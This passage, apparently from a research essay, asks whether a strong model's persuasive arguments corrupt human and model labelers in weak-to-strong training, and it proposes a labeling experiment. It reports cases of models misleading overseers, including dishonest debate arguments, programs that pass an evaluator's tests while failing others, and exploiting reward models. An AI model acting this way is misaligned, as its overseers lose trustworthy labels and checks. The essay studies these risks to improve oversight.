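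Strong models can also help without arguing for any answer. *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, 2025) describes a method in which the strong model writes a short decision tree for each item, and the weak model decides which parts of the tree to use in its label. The method worked on six preference datasets. As with background information, the strong model could mislead the labeler by leaving a consideration out of the tree, but the tree gives her no argument for a particular label.

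These experiments are small versions of the plan in the OpenAI essay described earlier, in which people judge some questions with assistance and the strong model extends their judgments to the rest. The labels can be imperfect, but assistance must add more knowledge than error, and the remaining errors must be ones the student won't copy. Sang and colleagues' results show that the first requirement can fail when the supervisor is too weak to follow the assistance.

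### Can a persuadable model stand in for a persuadable person?

The obvious way to fix weak-to-strong experiments is to let the small model read what the large one writes. The large model's arguments could then lead the small model into errors or correct its mistakes, but not necessarily as often as they would with human overseers.

Experiments that used model judges in place of people would have been too pessimistic about human oversight in one case and too optimistic in another. On Carro and colleagues' technology claims, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell 6 points after a debate, while people's rose about 10. On the claims about COVID-19, language models instructed to imitate particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A model that imitates a skeptic's opinions can still contain information about which claims are true.

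Choosing a model that is as accurate as the person it represents does not solve this. Suppose a person has the values from the first example ($a$ = 0.70, $h$ = 0.90, $d$ = 0.45) and a model judge has $a$ = 0.70, $h$ = 0.80 and $d$ = 0.30. They are equally accurate without an adviser. If an adviser argues for the right answer 70% of the time, the person's accuracy rises to 76.5% and the model's falls to 65%. Researchers using the model would conclude that arguments make labels less accurate, even though they make people's labels more accurate. A useful stand-in has to match all three values, and it should also make mistakes on similar items, because the pattern of mistakes affects what the student learns.

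Groups of human judges also differ from groups of model copies. Carro and colleagues put human judges who had seen the same debate into groups of three. Their majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence. Each person was presumably misled by somewhat different things, so their errors partly canceled. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from voting, and seven did no better than three. When the copies discussed the question, those in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, by contrast, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. If many people will label the data, a single small model is a poor substitute for them, even if it resembles each of them fairly well.

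A persuadable model judge is still more informative than a supervisor that reads nothing. Testing with one can show, with little effort, that an oversight method is easy to exploit, and Elasky and colleagues' two conditions suggest what to measure before relying on a particular judge. Their second condition may be worth measuring in people too, since someone who stops checking when an adviser appears has the same weakness even if the adviser's arguments would not have persuaded her.

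Some developers won't need to ask whether model judges resemble human overseers, because their overseer will be a model. For systems far beyond human ability, Sang and colleagues propose that people supervise the first generation with assistance, and that each aligned model then supervise the next. The mixed results for model judges are then direct evidence about the overseer, and the gains that people made from debate are no reason to expect similar gains from the models that replace them.

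## Collecting human labels without exposure to the model, and how to test the difference

The surest way to stop a model from persuading its overseers is to collect their labels before it has written anything. The overseers would label a fixed set of items on their own, as the small supervisor does in a standard weak-to-strong experiment, and the student would learn from those labels. The labels would still contain mistakes, but none caused by the model's persuasion. They would be enough for some tasks but not others, because much of what people want to check doesn't exist until the model produces it.

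### Items that people can label in advance

Science questions with given answers are the easiest case, because the questions and answers don't depend on what the student would say about them.

The main drawback of labeling blind is lower accuracy. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people answered exam questions and questions about stories they had little time to read. Those who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. People who label without seeing the model's output avoid the risk of being misled by it, but they also miss such gains.

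Blind labels are also limited by what people know. A developer might hope to get past this limit through easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model learns from items people can label and applies what it learns to items they can't. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) gives some support for this. A model given easy examples, such as third-grade problems, did almost as well on college problems as one given college examples.

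But persuasive cues can still mislead a student trained on correct labels. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to judge solutions to school math problems. In one version of the test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Every method they tried, including this one, did significantly worse on data modified this way. The labels about numbers were correct, but training on them did not teach the classifier to ignore an endorsement.

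Bowkis and colleagues are also doubtful about research tasks that call for judgment. They think models are good at such tasks mainly because they were trained with human or AI feedback on similar tasks, and much less because they generalize from tasks with checkable answers. If they are right, a developer who stopped collecting feedback on the model's own work would probably end up with a model that is worse at these tasks.

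### Items that are the model's own work

Nobody can label a program, a plan or a model's report of its own conduct without reading what the model wrote.

A reviewer can still make part of the judgment in advance. She can write tests before she sees the program, so that the model's text can't influence them. Before she reads a plan, she can list what it must achieve and what it may cost. For a report of the model's conduct, she can keep a log that the model can't edit and check the report against it.

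An evaluator who writes her tests in advance loses coverage, because they catch only the failures she thought of. In the experiment on misleading evaluators, the trained model's programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed others. The log of a long task may be too long for her to read, and if she asks the model for a summary, she is exposed to the model again.

Developers can also have people compare an older model's responses before the student has trained on anyone's approval. These labelers then don't see text that training has tuned to them, but the older model's responses may also be misleading.

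### Judging first and reading the model afterward

A less drastic measure is to record the overseer's own judgment, then show her the model's answer and let her revise. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw an AI system's estimates together with the X-ray. The other eight had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates. The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct diagnosis is most certain.

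| | Saw the AI at once | Diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, they mean that diagnosing first protects people a little from bad advice and costs them a little of the good. It would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time:

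$$4w > 2(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

where $w$ is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

The radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds, so their final diagnoses were close to blind labels. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and even when they had disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5%. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also made an initial estimate, but they gave the AI's advice much more weight. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own initial judgment had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's advice 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The difference between the studies may come from the task, since it is easier to move a numerical estimate partway toward the AI's than to reverse a diagnosis. Neither AI argued for its answer, so a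 persuasive model might have more influence in both settings.

Some annotation projects already work this way. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labeled short texts for what they reveal about the speaker, showed annotators a language model's answers only after they had given their own. The model's answers sometimes included things the annotators had missed. For example, an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian suggests the speaker is vegetarian, and strictly blind labeling would have left that label wrong.

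A developer who keeps both judgments can also see where the model's text changed a label, but not whether the change was an improvement. In the consultancies about COVID-19, discarding every changed label would have removed almost as many corrections as new mistakes.

### Removing explanations, and rotating labelers

Developers could show overseers the model's answer without its reasons. The debates about hidden stories lend this some support, since a model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. But even an answer without reasons influences people. In the X-ray study, a red flag appeared once the AI's confidence reached 60%. The flag raised the chance that a radiologist would report the finding by about 24 percentage points if she saw it from the start, and by 11 if she made her own diagnosis first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that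 crowdworkers' labels on a subjective task shifted toward a language model's suggestions. It leaves open whether experts would resist better. When the answer is a program, removing the comments takes out the argument, but code with hidden faults would still mislead a reviewer, and she would lose any honest help the comments gave.

Another option is to give each labeler only a few items, so that a model can't gain their trust or shift their standards over weeks of work. The items should also be unrelated. In one of Carro and colleagues' conditions, people read a debate about one claim and judged a different claim on the same topic. They were 58.4% accurate, about the same as people who judged the claim they had read about (57.6%). The 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so this is only weak evidence that an argument can affect labels on items it isn't about.

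Rotation doesn't prevent the same misleading argument from working on one newcomer after another, and no labeler would see it often enough to recognize the trick. It also makes it harder to find out who is reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned language models on crowdsourced labels while estimating each annotator's expertise. They treated each label as a mixture:

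$$P(\text{label}) = e\cdot\text{model's prediction} + (1-e)\cdot\text{random guess}$$

where $e$ is the annotator's expertise. On three datasets whose annotators varied in skill, this beat the best alternative, such as majority vote, by an average of 2.9 points. The method needs enough labels from each person to estimate her expertise, which rotation would prevent. It also assumes that unreliable people guess at random. If most annotators accepted the same bad argument, their errors would look like agreement, and the few who rejected it might look like the unreliable ones.

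A developer could instead collect human comparisons early, train a reward model on them, and use it to score everything the student writes later. The labelers would then never read text that later training had tuned to win approval. But the student could still learn to exploit the fixed reward model, as policies did in the experiments on overoptimization. Early labels also cover only the kinds of responses the early model gave, so they become less informative as the student changes.

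### Experiments that trained strong models on human labels

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used people as deliberately weak supervisors. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on their answers. The workers wrote without help from the model, so they were not exposed to it at this stage.

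In the next stage, workers spent 30 to 60 seconds comparing a human answer with one the student had written. In more than 20% of cases, they were at least moderately confident that the student's answer was better. For instance, one worker had explained "random forest" as a kind of woodland, and a participant replaced this with the student's correct account of a machine-learning method. Ye and colleagues swapped in the preferred answers, up to a tenth of the total in each of two rounds, and retrained the model from scratch each time. This improved the student more than the usual approach of training it directly on people's preferences.

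The workers in the second stage read the student's text, with no obvious harm. The results most resembled simulations in which a weak model wrote the answers and a perfectly reliable judge compared them. Ye and colleagues conclude that people can fairly easily compare answers to these instructions, even in a hurry. The student had also been trained to imitate human answers, not to win the comparisons. GPT-4o scored the final models, so if people and GPT-4o both prefer the same kind of plausible but wrong answer, that preference would count as a success.

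*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which people did badly as supervisors. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. They were right on 53.8% of the 48 pairs used as training examples and on 60% of the test pairs. A 70-billion-parameter model reached about 80% accuracy when its examples were labeled correctly, but fell well below that with the annotators' labels. The annotators couldn't do the task even though no model had argued with them, so blind labeling would not have fixed their errors.

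The same team had the model generate its own labels by searching for a logically consistent set in which each label was predictable from the others. This reached 79.7% on the blog posts. On a dataset of assistant responses, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Dropping human labels would also remove persuasion, but the method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers decided to prefer poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. People still have to say what they want, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect that people will also have to check that the model has understood it.

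In a more encouraging case, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained a chess model on records of human games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that this can happen when the model is made to favor its most likely moves. Intuitively, players' mistakes differ, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. Moves are not labels, but the result fits the expectation that students can correct human errors when they are scattered.

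None of these experiments compared labels for the same items from people who had read the strong model's arguments and people who had not, and then trained a student on each set of labels.

### The missing experiment

That comparison is feasible with existing models. Burns and colleagues note that their setup can be used to compare methods that improve supervision with methods that improve generalization, and it would work here with people added.

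Each item would be a question with a proposed answer that the supervisor marks as right or wrong. The researchers need to know the correct answers. People working alone should be about 70% accurate, so that they have correct judgments they could be persuaded to abandon, and the strong model should be able to do much better. Half the proposed answers should be wrong, because Elasky and colleagues found that judges who hear only the proposer's side tend to approve too many answers.

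**Supervisors.** There would be six sets of labels:

| | No argument | Honest argument | Dishonest argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A | B | C |
| Small model | D | E | F |

The strong model that later serves as the student, or a copy of it, should write honest arguments for the correct verdict and dishonest arguments for the wrong one. One group of people should label without arguments and another with them, because a person asked twice would be committed to her first answer. The group that reads arguments should get honest and dishonest ones in random order, so that they can't learn to do the opposite of what they are told.

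The small model should judge every item in a fresh session. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that showing model judges an earlier verdict flipped 10.18% of their correct judgments toward a wrong label and prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made.

No realistic assistant is always honest or always dishonest. Since B and C cover the same items, the researchers can match any share of honest arguments by mixing labels from the two, for example 90% from B and 10% from C. This assumes that people would respond to each argument the same way if dishonest ones were rarer. Jones and colleagues' results suggest this is reasonable when people never learn the right answers, because an adviser's record then made little difference to how often it persuaded them.

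The researchers would train one student model on each set of labels, repeating the training several times to measure how much results vary. They would also train one on correct labels to find the strong ceiling. They would need to test the students as well as the labels, because a small number of labeling errors may have a large effect on the student. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a few errors by the judge of a debate can cause a large error in what a model learns from the verdicts.

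**Controls.** If arguments lower people's accuracy from 70% to 61.4%, the researchers would take the unaided labels in A and, for every 1,000, change 86 randomly chosen correct labels to wrong ones. A student trained on this control learns from labels that are just as inaccurate, but whose extra errors have no pattern. The researchers would also need a small model that reads no arguments and is 61.4% accurate, perhaps from an earlier stage of training.

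### What each result would mean

Weak-to-strong results would be too optimistic about the labels if people labeled less accurately with arguments than without them when a realistic share of the arguments were honest. The experiment could also find the share of honest arguments at which seeing arguments neither helps nor hurts accuracy. If current assistants are honest more often than that, the results are too pessimistic about the labels.

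Weak-to-strong experiments would overestimate how well students learn if the student trained on persuaded people's labels did worse than the student trained on labels from an equally inaccurate small model. Doing worse than the control student, whose labels contain random errors, would not show this, because students correct random errors so easily. The control still helps test whether the errors that arguments cause have a pattern that students copy.

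Even that reading needs some care, because the student could do fairly well on labels with persuaded errors without having learned anything from its overseer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared their model's self-generated labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the self-generated labels worked substantially better. They suspect that these labels were closer to how the model already understood the task. The same might be true of persuaded errors if the student sincerely believed the arguments it wrote. To detect this, the researchers should also measure the student's accuracy before any training.

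If arguments changed the small model's labels in much the same way as people's, later experiments could replace people with small models that read arguments. If arguments shifted the two sets of labels in opposite directions, results from model judges would be weak evidence about human oversight.

### How many people it would take

A fall from 70% to 61.4% is 8.6 points, the average effect of rhetoric on verdicts in the detective-story debates. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

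$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.70\times0.30+0.614\times0.386]}{(0.70-0.614)^2} \approx 475$$

independent labels. A larger effect is much easier to find. The 15-point fall among quiz-takers whom Claude misled would take only about 160 labels per arm. With 80 or 90 people per arm, as in Carro and colleagues' consultancy and simplest debate, an experiment would detect the 8.6-point fall less than a quarter of the time.

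Labels from one person are not independent, because some people are more careful or more gullible than others. If each person labels $m$ items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of any two of her labels, the number required grows to

$$475 \times [1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.1, which researchers would need to check in a pilot study. Ye and colleagues gave each worker 15 instructions to answer or 50 pairs to compare.

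| Items per person | Labels per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 475 |
| 5 | 665 | 133 |
| 15 | 1,140 | 76 |
| 50 | about 2,800 | about 56 |

Fifteen items per person looks like a sensible compromise. The three human arms would then need about 230 people, fewer than half as many as Carro and colleagues recruited, and each arm would produce slightly more labels than the 1,000 answers Ye and colleagues used to train their student. Detecting small differences between students might require more labels. Testing each student on 2,000 held-out questions would measure its accuracy to within about two points, but a different group of labelers might produce a different student, so the researchers should also retrain on labels from random subsets of the people.

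The results would depend heavily on how the strong model learned to argue. A model that only follows an instruction to defend an answer has not been trained to persuade these labelers. A second version of the experiment should use a model first trained on the approval of similar people, since frozen judges began to fail under that kind of training. Measuring changes in trust would need a third version, in which the same labelers work with the model for weeks and the researchers occasionally include items without an argument to see whether the labelers' own checking has declined.
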